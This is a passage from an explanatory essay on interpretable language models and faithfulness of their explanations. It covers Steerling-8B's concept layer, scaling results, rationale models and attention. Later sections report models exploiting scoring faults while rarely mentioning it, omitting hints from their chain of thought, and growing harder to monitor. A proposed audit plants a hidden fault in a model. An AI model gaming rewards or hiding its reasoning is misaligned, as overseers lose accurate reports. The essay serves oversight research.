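The three parts always add up to h exactly, even if the concepts are meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. The exact split is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The output layer receives the same vector whatever scores the concepts get, so editing a score changes the output only if the residual is held fixed.

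A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* similarly objected to Guide Labs' February announcement of the same name (2026) that training might align the scores with the labels without giving the concepts any influence on the model's decisions. The best evidence against this comes from the announcement, which reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that test left the unknown concepts in place, so it doesn't show that the named concepts are enough. Guide Labs also kept the residual in the final design because a smaller model trained without one performed much worse.

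Steerling-8B offers two other explanations. It can highlight the words in the prompt that influenced an output, by measuring how the output changes as each word is gradually replaced with a blank. Blanks are a normal input for this model, so the comparison is fairer than in a model that has never seen them. It can also list similar passages from the training data, which a program finds by searching an index built with a different model. This list fails the computation-path test, and Guide Labs says it shows similarity, not cause.

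### Four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_language + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_independence

- The language loss penalises wrong guesses for the blanks.
- The concept loss compares the concept scores with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the program computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
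- The reconstruction loss subtracts the vectors of the labelled concepts from h and trains the unknown part to match what is left. This pushes the residual towards zero.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, to stop the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. It detects only linear relations.

These losses alone would not prevent leakage, because the language loss rewards concept scores that carry extra information about the next word. Early in training, the program therefore replaces the predicted scores with the true labels, but it does this less and less often and has stopped by the end. It also drops the residual at random, at first 10% of the time and later 30%.

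The low reported concept loss, 0.002, is weak evidence that the model recognizes concepts, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' other figure is more informative. In 96.2% of comparisons, the model scores a concept higher for a randomly chosen text that contains it than for one that doesn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

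### Steering by a concept's vector

Because each named concept has a vector, a user can push the model towards a topic without changing the prompt. The program scales the concept's vector K to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every blank, from a chosen layer of the network onwards:

h ← h + γ K / ‖K‖

The multiplier γ differs between concepts. If a concept's vector can raise a token's score by at most 0.5 and the designer wants a maximum effect of 5, γ is 10.

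*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how good the text was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

Asking for the topic works about as well. In a test with 72 concepts, Guide Labs combined the two ratings, each from 0 to 2, using a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low.

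| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

About a third of the concepts never became active after the main training run, however strongly the program injected their vectors. That run had not included such injections, so Guide Labs added short training phases that rewarded the model for responding to them. A vector on the computation path therefore doesn't automatically give users control.

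To suppress a concept, the program lowers only the scores that the concept would have raised. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing, for example, would make words about publishing less likely, but it would also raise the scores of words whose vectors point the opposite way, such as "breakpoints".

### Does the cost stay fixed?

The most important claim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is that the price of interpretability doesn't grow with scale. Guide Labs compared four families of models: autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For several computing budgets, the team trained models of different sizes and found the size with the lowest loss. It then fitted power laws to the results:

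best loss = a × C^α

best size = b × C^β

C is the amount of computation. A loss exponent α of −0.060 means that ten times as much computation multiplies the best loss by 10^−0.060, or 0.87. The team also estimated a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Brackets in the table show 90% intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent α | Size exponent β | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
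| Autoregressive | −0.060 [−0.062, −0.058] | 0.528 [0.503, 0.551] | 1.86 [1.52, 1.93] |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 [−0.072, −0.067] | 0.621 [0.580, 0.698] | 1.19 [0.49, 1.59] |
| Diffusion | −0.053 [−0.057, −0.049] | 0.632 [0.541, 0.707] | 2.66 [1.95, 2.84] |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 [−0.075, −0.069] | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 [0.14, 2.47] |

For the last size exponent, an appendix gives one value in its text and the other in its table.

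Guide Labs concludes that concepts shift the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset". But even a fixed shift in an exponent has an effect that grows with computation. With exponents of −0.060 and −0.070, every tenfold increase in computation changes the ratio of the two losses by about 2% in favour of the model with concepts. Taken literally, these exponents imply that models with a concept layer would eventually perform better than those without one.

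Guide Labs offers a more plausible explanation for the steeper slopes. Every model gets the same list of concepts, whatever its size, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models waste much of their capacity on this layer. That handicap shrinks as models grow, which mostly explains why the loss falls faster, but the experiments stop too early to show what performance penalty remains.

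The computing budgets used for the fits also span a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, although Guide Labs speaks of three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets. It is the only model so far outside the range, and there is no equivalent model without concepts to compare it with.

For this model, Guide Labs tested how well the small ones predict a large one. It fitted the formula

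loss = floor + A / P^a + B / D^b

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and Steerling-8B reached 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. A simple power law without a floor predicted 2.25, so the formula did much better. Still, even a perfect prediction would not reveal what the same model would have achieved without concepts, and the error of 0.11 could be larger than the cost in question.

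The data make a rapidly growing performance loss unlikely, at least within the tested range, but they don't show whether the loss stays fixed, slowly shrinks or slowly grows.

Guide Labs also reports that its measures of interpretability improve with scale. All four measures improved in the small models, but the predictions for Steerling-8B depend on the formula used. Its independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55. That is better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on computation alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that used parameters and tokens separately and fitted the small models better. Instruction tuning then raised the loss to 2.86, so the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more in the version meant for users.

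### How good is the model?

The base models below took seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and the instruction-tuned versions took six, some of them harder. The computation figures are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training tokens | Computation (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
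| Steerling-8B | 1.35 trillion | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 1.3 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 2.6 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 11 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B scored higher than Llama 2, a 2023 model, with somewhat less computation. It scored lower than Llama 3, but this is easy to excuse because Llama 3 used about eleven times as much computation. Its deficits against the other two models are harder to excuse. LLaDA, also a diffusion model of the same size, scored ten points higher with less than twice Steerling-8B's computation, and OLMo 2 scored 15.7 points higher with less than three times Steerling-8B's computation. The scores come from different reports, and OLMo 2's 79.8 on one science test, compared with 53.1 for Llama 3, probably reflects a different test format. Without that test, OLMo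 2 still leads Steerling-8B by 13.7 points.

After instruction tuning, Llama 3's lead over Steerling-8B grew from 8.4 to 21.8 points, and LLaDA's grew from 10.2 to 21.1. OLMo 2's lead grew less, from 15.7 to 18.1. The tests also changed, which may explain part of this.

The benchmarks also don't show that the concept layer caused the deficit. Guide Labs found other faults in its main training run. The data contained too little mathematics and code, and late in training the program blanked out so much text that the model's knowledge scores fell. After training on another 150 billion tokens with a better mix of data and fewer blanks, the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. A more experienced team might have built a much better model with the same concept layer.

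### Two other designs

CB-LLM, from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Chung-En Sun, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025), adds a concept layer to an existing language model. For text classification, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a second model scores how closely each text matches each concept. A program then zeroes the scores of concepts that belong to the wrong class. The language model learns to predict the corrected scores, and a linear layer uses them to predict the class. Accuracy stays close to that of the same model without the concept layer. But because the correction uses each text's true class, the model may learn about the class as well as the concepts from these scores.

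A second version generates text using a few broad concepts, which for news are world, sport, business and technology. These can't determine every word of an article, so a side channel carries the remaining information. According to Gao and colleagues, adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this channel. One network is trained to predict the concepts from the channel, while the channel is trained to make those predictions fail. Switching from "sport" to "business" should then produce a business article, but the concepts explain little about why the model chose a particular sentence.

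OpenAI's approach needs no list of concepts. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small networks on Python code. After each training step, they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest, so each unit connected to only a few others. For a given task, they then removed as many units as they could while the network still performed well. The remaining units form a circuit, a small diagram of the computation.

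One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has four steps:

1. It records single and double quotation marks in separate places.
2. Two units combine these records into a signal for "there is a quotation mark here" and another for which kind it is.
3. An attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.
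4. The output layer predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the network, and the network fails when they remove the circuit. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss. These circuits explain more than Steerling-8B's concepts do, because they show how the network gets from input to output, not just what is present in its final state. However, a sparse network needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability.

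| | Steerling-8B | CB-LLM | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Concept scores, highlights, similar texts | Concept scores | Circuit diagrams |
| Scope | Local scores, global concept vectors | Local scores, global weights | One task at a time |
| Supervision | Automatic labels for the whole corpus | Concepts and scores from other models | None beyond the text itself |
| Main cost | Labelling the corpus; effect on ability unmeasured at full size | Separate concepts and training for each dataset | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
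| Largest scale | 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

The circuits fall between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. They consist of parts that the network uses, but researchers have to find them after training. The sparsity is built in, and it makes researchers much more likely to find a circuit they can read.

### The case for explaining ordinary models afterwards

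None of these designs is nearly as large or capable as the leading models. Also, most people who want to understand a language model need to understand one that already exists. For example, if an ordinary model attacks a real computer system, investigators can't wait for its developer to train a more interpretable successor.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which explains why the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have misbehaved in notable ways, and investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The chain of thought is becoming less useful for monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI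 reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read a model's internal activity could provide information that the chain of thought leaves out.

Such tools are improving. The Jacobian lens, for example, translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, using the average effect of that activity on the output, but some positions in a text produce very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a version that groups similar activity, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

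Steerling-8B's concept layer is less suited to that task. It comes after the opaque network, where most of the reasoning happens, and its concepts are almost all topics. A score for tenancy law can explain why "lease" is a likely word, but it would not reveal a plan to mislead a tenant.

Post-hoc tools have serious problems too. The most popular in recent years have been sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries of learned patterns also supplied the concepts for AnyBottle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different dictionaries. Partly random autoencoders also did as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour. Passing these tests is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the patterns in the dictionary.

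This criticism applies to sparse autoencoders and the usual tests of them, not to every post-hoc method. Researchers can also change part of an ordinary model and observe the effect. Gao and colleagues consider explanations based on such experiments more faithful, but so detailed that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Part of the criticism also applies to Steerling-8B. Its named concepts come from a fixed list, but its 101,000 unnamed ones could differ from one training run to the next.

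Lindsey's update doesn't show that ordinary models can be fully explained after training. The team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable parts, but its priorities shifted substantially over the past year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still work on ordinary models because those are the models in use.

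### A test at larger scale

The missing experiment would compare pairs of models trained on the same data, in the same order and with the same computation, one with the concept layer and one without. Steerling-8B's main training run took 320 graphics processors about 21 days, so many companies could afford to train a counterpart. Pairs at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with repeated runs at the smallest size to measure chance variation, would show whether the gap in loss stays the same, shrinks or grows as models get larger. Developers should then train both models in each pair to follow instructions and to reason, since leading models go through both stages and the concept layer might reduce performance more there.

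A third model at the smallest size should have its concept labels shuffled among the chunks. If it scored as well on concept contribution as the properly labelled model, a high score would not be evidence that the names are right. The results should also list named and unnamed concepts separately.

Developers could also use the twin models, one built with concepts and one without, to settle whether built-in explanations or post-hoc methods work better. They would plant the same hidden fault in both, such as a tendency to recommend one company's products whenever a user mentions debt. One team of investigators would get the model with concepts and its built-in explanations, and another would get the ordinary model and the best post-hoc tools. Each team would have a week to find the fault, predict when it appears and remove it without harming the model's other abilities. A third team should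 use the post-hoc tools on the model with concepts, because the two approaches may work better together.

If the built-in explanations won clearly and the loss gap stayed small up to 70 billion parameters, developers would have a good reason to train their next large models this way. If the post-hoc team did equally well, developers would have little reason to label trillions of tokens and redesign the output layer.

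## Do built-in explanations match what the model computes?

A built-in explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes what the model computed, and an unfaithful explanation will mislead investigators who use it to search for a hidden fault. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the model uses it to compute the prediction. Suppose a score labelled "bone spurs" partly reflects which hospital took the X-ray. Changing the score changes the prediction, so the score passes the computation-path test, but its label is still misleading.

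### Five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore divides faithfulness into five conditions:

- Use: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much the output will change if someone changes one of those variables. The gap between the predicted and the actual change must not exceed a tolerance ξ.
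- Familiarity: the changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
- Naming: the human description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developers report what is left over.

The formula rating = 3.2 − 2 × staleness + fruitiness shows how the conditions differ. It predicts that lowering staleness from 0.9 to 0.1 will raise the rating by 1.6, and the rating rises by exactly that much, so agreement is perfect. Setting staleness to 40 would violate the familiarity condition, because the scores in training ran from 0 to 1. If the staleness score also rises when a reviewer swears, the naming condition fails, although the arithmetic is still exact. If a side channel adds an unexplained 1.5 stars, coverage falls.

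The self-explaining network that computes x² with a weight of x fails on agreement because the weight predicts only about half of the change in output when x changes slightly.

Guide Labs calls the first three conditions causal and the last two semantic, and a model can meet one group without the other. In its example, the variable for a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. Editing the variable has exactly the predicted effect, but "sports" describes only part of what the variable encodes.

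The conditions apply to particular explanations, and Guide Labs does not claim that every part of a model that meets them is understandable. Developers choose the tolerance and the required coverage, so readers need both numbers to judge a claim that a model meets the conditions.

### A stricter criterion

Merry and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in December 2025. They treat a model as a graph of connected operations and divide it into parts. The test requires a claim about what each part does, with evidence that the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment. It requires the same for each combination of parts. For example, if one part computes the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure, a reader still has to learn whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

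A model is inherently explainable if a complete set of such claims exists, but it is explained only once somebody has written them down and checked them. Merry and colleagues did this for PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They wrote 12 explanations for single predictors, four for groups of predictors such as demographics, and one for the whole model. For age, for example, they wrote that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8%. They drafted the text with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications.

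The criterion explains why people disagree about large linear models. A regression with five features easily meets it. In a regression with 10,000 features, each coefficient is just as clear, but most readers cannot use a sum of 10,000 terms as an explanation. Such a model might still meet the criterion if its features fell into meaningful groups.

Merry and colleagues also argue that dense neural networks fail their criterion for explainability. Even a small network, with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, has 336 connections and so about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, far too many to search for meaningful parts. This count rules out checking every subset, but a better search might still find the parts. Merry and colleagues also present their criterion as sufficient, not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

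The two standards can give different results. A concept bottleneck for knee X-rays could meet all five of Guide Labs' conditions even if nobody understood how its first stage detects bone spurs, but it would fail Merry and colleagues' stricter criterion until somebody explained that stage. The regression with 10,000 well-named features also meets the five conditions but fails the stricter criterion for most audiences.

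### What readable models guarantee

Rule lists, small trees and additive models meet three of the five conditions by construction. The model uses every term in the explanation, the terms predict the effect of any change exactly, and the explanation covers everything the model computes.

Whether a changed input still resembles the training data depends on the change. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, were always equal in the training data. The formulas x₁ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ each correctly give their own model's output when only x₁ rises, but neither model was trained on such a case.

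A readable model takes its names from the table's columns and can't correct a misleading one. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero meant a normal heart rate. In the arrest data, "prior offences" counts only offences that the authorities recorded. The asthma column was accurate, but patients with a history of asthma would probably go straight to intensive care, which the column's name doesn't indicate. Merry and colleagues explicitly accept this limit. Their evidence concerns only whether a claim is true of the model, so a model can be inherently explainable and still be wrong about the world.

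In models for text and images, the names or pictures attached to intermediate variables may also be wrong, even if the data are perfect, because the models learn those variables themselves.

### How a highlight can carry the answer in code

A select-then-predict model bases its rating only on the words it highlights. That guarantee holds even when the words mean nothing.

Suppose every beer review is rated either 1.5 or 4 stars, and the selector receives "the aroma is stale, but the price is fair" and "the aroma is fresh, but the price is high". It could select the words about the aroma, or it could select "the" from every bad review and "is" from every good one, and the predictor would learn which rating each word stands for. The table applies the training loss of Lei and colleagues, with the same penalties as before, to invented predicted ratings.

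| True rating | Selected words | Predicted rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | the aroma is stale | 1.6 | 0.0022 |
| 1.5 | the | 1.5 | **0.0009** |
| 4 | the aroma is fresh | 3.9 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | is | 4.0 | **0.0015** |

The code is shorter and at least as accurate, so training pushes the model toward it. It also passes the computation-path test, since replacing "the" with "is" changes the rating from 1.5 to 4. It fails the naming condition because people read a highlight as the evidence for a rating, and "the" is not evidence for any rating.

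Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, showed how easily this can happen. They built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words. The results below compare it with the original design on reviews of a beer's appearance, with about 10% of the words selected.

| Selector | Accuracy | Selected words that match human highlights |
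|---|---|---|
| Original design of Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Predicts the label first, with a third network | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Accuracy was 87.6% with the full text. Predicting the label first recovered nearly all the lost accuracy but made the highlights much worse. The remedy is the third network, which is trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when that network fails. If the selector sends only "the", it leaves out "stale", which the third network can use to predict the label.

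In a harder version of the task, where the reviews discussed only appearance, a separate classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on the words that the label-first selector had left out, nearly as high as the 87.0% from the selected words. Training with the third network reduced accuracy on the left-out words to 73.6%.

The original design did not collapse in these tests, since most of its words came from the right sentences. Codes are also less useful when the model has to predict a precise rating, because two words can distinguish only two values. When Yu and colleagues trained the original design on numerical ratings, 90.1% of the words came from the right sentences. The failure does not always happen, but it is a risk that developers need to test for.

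Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) propose a different remedy in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. They train a rival selector to find words in bad reviews that look like the evidence from good ones. Commas and full stops occur in both kinds of review, so the rival can copy any code based on punctuation, and the code stops being useful.

Codes can also be hard to detect. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that contains a hidden classifier. If the classifier decides that a review is positive, the selector picks the three most positive words. Otherwise, it picks the three most negative. The highlights would look sensible, so comparing them with human highlights cannot reveal that the hidden classifier made the decision.

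Zheng and colleagues also replaced single words in film reviews with words of similar meaning, such as "piece" with "slice". When the prediction stayed the same, the highlight changed in 23% of cases for Lei and colleagues' model and 34% for Bastings and colleagues' model. In Bastings and colleagues' model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge tried to match highlights to the original and altered sentences. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing. The highlights still showed what the predictor received, but the students could not work out how the selector chose them.

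### Finding and breaking the codes

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% right on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The 95% accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had memorised meaningless patterns. The experiment shows how readily a predictor will learn from such patterns, but it doesn't show a selector using them to send signals, because the fragments were chosen at random.

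Liu and colleagues test for codes more directly. They train an attacker to select words from bad reviews that make the predictor call the reviews good, and words from good reviews that make it call them bad. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "good", the attacker can select a full stop from a bad review. The attack succeeded very often against the standard design. To fix this, they train the predictor to give a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker selects. The attack then succeeded about half the time, and the overlap with human highlights improved in all nine beer experiments with the standard design, by up to nine points.

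One objection is that the attacker may also select real praise from a bad review, in which case the remedy would train the predictor to ignore real evidence. Liu and colleagues reply that praise is more common in good reviews, so the predictor should still classify praise as positive with at least 75% confidence.

A selector can also encode information by leaving a feature out. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate below 20 °C and on iced drinks above it, so temperature matters every day. If the selector withholds temperature only on warm days, and the program replaces it with zero, the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The explanation then wrongly lists temperature as unimportant on all warm days.

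Ellinson and colleagues' method replaces the features the selector leaves out with values drawn at random from the data. On a warm day the predictor might receive 8 °C, which would distort its prediction, so the selector has to give it the real temperature. Leakage is impossible if the random values fit the features that remain. But Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature separately, which is easier but can produce odd combinations that a predictor might learn to recognise. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

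### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are part of the computation, but a large weight on a word may not mean that the word decided the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on networks that read a text in both directions and then averaged their internal states, weighted by attention. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the model's output at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative.

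This is possible because these networks' internal state for each word also contains information from its neighbours. Suppose the states for "what", "a" and "waste" contribute −4.6, −4.5 and −4.6, because all three reflect that the review is negative. Any weighted average is then about −4.6, which corresponds to an output of 0.01. If each word were processed separately, only "waste" would have a strongly negative state, and moving weight from it to the other words would change the prediction.

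The experiments fit this account. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with how much small changes to each word affected the prediction, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 for networks that mix information between words and about 0.65 for a simpler network that doesn't. Randomly scrambling the weights often made little difference to the predictions. Diabetes detection from medical records was an exception, because a few words are very strong evidence and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions a lot.

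Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced a model's attention weights without checking whether the trained component that computes them could ever produce the replacements. Jain and Wallace had also replaced the weights separately for each text. An average film review gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is not surprising that they could preserve it. In Guide Labs' terms, this is an objection about familiarity.

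Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They also checked whether attention was needed at all:

- On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. Attention can't explain much there, because the model hardly needs it.
- On film reviews, a retrained model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. Such models exist, though their weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
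- When a simpler network had to use fixed weights from another model, it scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a retrained model. On anaemia records, however, the retrained model's weights worked just as well as the original ones.

The last experiment shows that attention usually picks out words useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the one true explanation.

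Later work found that the answer depends on the task and on how the model is trained. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the retraining method to question answering and sentence-pair tasks and could not produce alternative attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) showed that alternative weights were harder to find when the model also learned to predict masked words.

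The four researchers in the dispute wrote the FRESH paper together in 2020. The method's guarantee holds whether or not attention weights are faithful.

### Concept scores that contain more than their names

The scores in a concept bottleneck can encode more than whether a concept is present. For example, the first stage might score "bone spurs present" at 0.80 for an X-ray of a moderate case and 0.95 for a severe one. Both scores mean that bone spurs are present, but the second stage can learn to predict a severe case when the score is above 0.9. The exact scores then encode the grade that the concepts are supposed to explain. If a radiologist sets both scores to 1, they no longer distinguish the two cases.

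Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model scored handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and used the scores to predict whether a digit was even or odd. Both concepts are absent from images of other digits, so accurate scores would not help with the prediction, but the model's scores still predicted whether those digits were even or odd better than chance.

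Researchers can measure leakage by comparing the model's scores with the true concept labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Enrico Parisini and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more the scores reveal about the final label than the true concepts do, and makes a similar comparison for what each score reveals about the other concepts. Both measures were good predictors of how models respond to corrections. Concept embedding models, which replace each score with a list of numbers, leaked substantially in every setting tested.

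Rounding the scores removes the decimals but usually lowers accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by Antonio Almudévar and colleagues, instead trains each concept's part of the layer to keep only the information needed for that concept. Tapli and colleagues' non-linear step and Guide Labs' use of true labels early in training also reduce leakage, but no result so far shows that any of these methods eliminates it.

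Leakage does not affect use or agreement. The second stage still multiplies 0.95 by its weight, so a table of contributions adds up exactly even when the names don't fully describe what the values encode.

### Prototypes that match for the wrong reasons

A prototype network's similarity score is exact, but it measures the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of two patches, and those descriptions may not correspond to what people see.

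Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether ProtoPNet's explanations match what it computes in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They made barely noticeable changes to a photograph that caused the network to match a prototype of a bird's head with the bird's stomach. Such deliberate attacks are rare in ordinary use. Their other experiment is more worrying in practice, because it found that the faint traces JPEG compression leaves in a photograph also affected which prototypes matched.

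PIP-Net addresses the problem during training. It receives two altered versions of the same image, for instance with different colours, and learns to assign the same prototypes to corresponding patches. This makes the matches less sensitive to changes that people ignore, but it does not guarantee that everything a prototype matches looks alike.

The displayed patch can also mislead readers about which part of the image influenced the match. A deep image network's description of a patch depends on pixels well outside it, so a box around a wing may leave out a branch that affected the result.

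### Reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

A chain of thought can fail to match what the model computes, either because its steps have no effect on the answer or because something it leaves out determines the answer.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models use the reasoning steps they write. They cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model changed its answer. It often did on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that the model could answer those others without the written steps.

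In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for omissions by asking two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and another put the answer in the question's hidden data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint, and they corrected the results for switches expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

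Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, models learned to exploit scoring faults in practice tasks. They did so in more than 99% of cases, but in most task types they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

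These hints were easy to use without any written work. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the test with hints that a model had to decode step by step, and the chain of thought almost always showed the decoding. A chain of thought is therefore much better evidence about work that the model can't do without writing it down.

The comparisons of 2026 models that Lindsey cites suggest that the amount of such work is shrinking. The 2025 rates apply to two older models and are not estimates for current ones, but the trend gives no reason to expect that the problem has gone away.

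In Guide Labs' terms, an omitted hint is a failure of coverage, because the question can affect the answer without going through the written reason. Forcing the model to answer from its written reason alone would prevent this, but the reason could then simply state the answer. *RORA* (2024) notes that such a reason can score very well on measures of how much a reason helps predict the label.

### Testing the steps before the last one

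In these failures, the built-in explanation usually describes the last step of the computation exactly, but an opaque network produces the inputs to that step. Checking the arithmetic in the last step can't reveal a fault in the network before it. To find such a fault, testers have to change the input, or move a variable into a different context, and run the model again.

| Format | What is exact | Change to make | Sign of a problem |
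|---|---|---|---|
| Selected words | The predictor received only these words | Select the same neutral word from a review with the opposite rating | The predicted rating follows the word |
| Attention | The weights used in the average | Delete a word with a large weight from the text | The prediction stays the same |
| Concept scores | Each score's contribution | Edit the image so that one named property changes and the others don't | The wrong scores move, or the right one doesn't |
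| Prototypes | The similarity calculation | Compress the image, or change what lies outside the matched patch | The match changes although the patch looks the same |
| Chain of thought | The text that the model wrote before its answer | Add a hint, or alter a step | The answer follows an unmentioned hint, or ignores the altered step |

Inputs used to test an explanation also need to resemble the training data. Deleting a word can leave a sentence unlike anything the model was trained on, so the prediction may change because the sentence is strange rather than because the word mattered. Deletion can also miss a word that matters when another word expresses the same verdict. For example, deleting "waste" may not change the prediction if "boring" remains. Testers can reduce both problems by substituting natural alternatives and changing several related words together.

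They can also find out how sensitive a test is by planting a fault. For example, they could train one selector to use the code with "the" and "is", and another to use the disguised version that Zheng and colleagues describe. Sending "the" from a good review to the predictor would expose the simple code. The same test probably wouldn't expose the disguised one, because an honest predictor would also read "dreadful" as "bad". To catch that, testers would have to study the selector itself, for instance by adding a sentence that reverses the verdict of a mixed review and checking whether the selector stops highlighting criticism that is still there.

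## Which explanations help people?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Whether it helps depends on what that person is trying to do, and researchers test at least four things:

- Predicting the model: people see a new case and guess the model's output.
- Noticing mistakes: they judge whether a particular prediction is wrong.
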